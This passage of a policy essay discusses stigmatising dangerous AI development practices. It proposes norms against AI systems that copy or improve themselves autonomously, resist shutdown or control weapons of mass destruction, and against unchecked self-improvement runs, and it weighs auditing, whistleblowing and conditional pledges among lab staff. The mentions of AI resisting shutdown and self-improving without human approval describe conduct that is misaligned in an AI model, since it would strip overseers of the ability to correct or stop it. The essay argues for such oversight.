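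*Say No To Reckless AI* also says that nobody should design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Newport, who is more sceptical, objects to agents that run for days at a time with hacking tools, few safety checks and no human supervision. He thinks the labs could stop developing them while losing almost none of their expected revenue. That may be too optimistic, because customers also pay for agents that can work alone for long periods. But the overlap between the two lists suggests that people who disagree about superintelligence could still condemn some of the same acts.

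This approach would also build on the deferral argument. Researchers who say they would stop at a dangerous point could agree now that passing it without permission would be disgraceful. They would give up nothing today, much as the mirror-life scientists gave up little in 2024.

Self-improvement is much harder to recognise than a pregnancy, however. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the norm can't rely on people noticing the first time AI helps to build its successor. They would have to agree on a definition, as the UN did for weapons of mass destruction. One possible definition is a training run in which AI chooses the experiments and changes the next model without a person approving each change. A lab could get round this by having an employee approve everything without reading it, so the norm would need to specify what counts as a real check.

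Outsiders also can't see what happens inside a lab. The He case suggests that people who know about a shameful act may keep quiet, so the norm would have to treat silence as shameful too, and whistleblowers would need protection. A lab could choose a friendly auditor and claim to have met the standard. AI Safety Connect tries to prevent this by asking that auditors, rather than companies, decide what to test, and that auditors publish their findings independently.

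A narrow norm could make any work it doesn't condemn look respectable, including work that brings superintelligence much closer. People who think labs should stop now will find that unacceptable, but they could still support the norm as a first step, since it would at least establish that some ways of building AI are shameful.

### Would stigma drive out the careful first?

The strongest practical objection to stigma is that it affects conscientious people most. Suppose 80% of a careful researcher's friends disapprove of her job, compared with 10% of a careless colleague's. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, stigma costs her $160,000 a year and him $20,000. If each would lose $100,000 by leaving, she leaves and he stays, which makes the lab slightly smaller and much more reckless.

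*A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* urges critics to denounce everyone who works on superintelligence as "traitors to our species", including safety staff at the labs, whose work it calls "performative". It offers redemption to those who blow the whistle and join the campaign against superintelligence. That offer is sensible, because people who see no chance of redemption have a strong reason to defend what they did. But the post asks for months of shame and despair first, which would be counterproductive because many people would respond by avoiding their critics and trusting only their colleagues.

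One reply is that peers could exempt people whose work mainly reduces the danger. That would keep more of the careful people in the labs, but the labs might then describe more of their work as safety research, in some cases accurately. Peers would have to judge people by the work they actually do, which is difficult when much of it is secret.

Shaming particular acts avoids more of the problem. A careful researcher could keep her job without losing her friends' respect, as long as she refused to start an unchecked self-improvement run. The norm would also strengthen her position, because she could tell her manager that the lab would struggle to hire good people after such a run. Careless colleagues might still agree to do it, but if the run needed her skills, the lab would have to listen to her.

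The selection effect should also weaken as the norm spreads. If 80% of the careless researcher's friends came to disapprove too, stigma would also cost him $160,000, and he would leave. The danger is therefore greatest when careful people have accepted a norm but hardly anyone else has. That stage can last for decades, as it did with votes for women.

Researchers could try to shorten it with a conditional pledge. Many treaties take effect only once a set number of countries have ratified them, so no country has to commit alone. Staff at the leading labs could promise to refuse any unchecked self-improvement run once, say, half of the research staff at each lab had made the same promise. Until then, careful researchers would have no reason to leave, and a trusted outsider could keep the names secret. If the pledge never reached half, the count would still show how many people were willing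 to refuse if half their colleagues did too.
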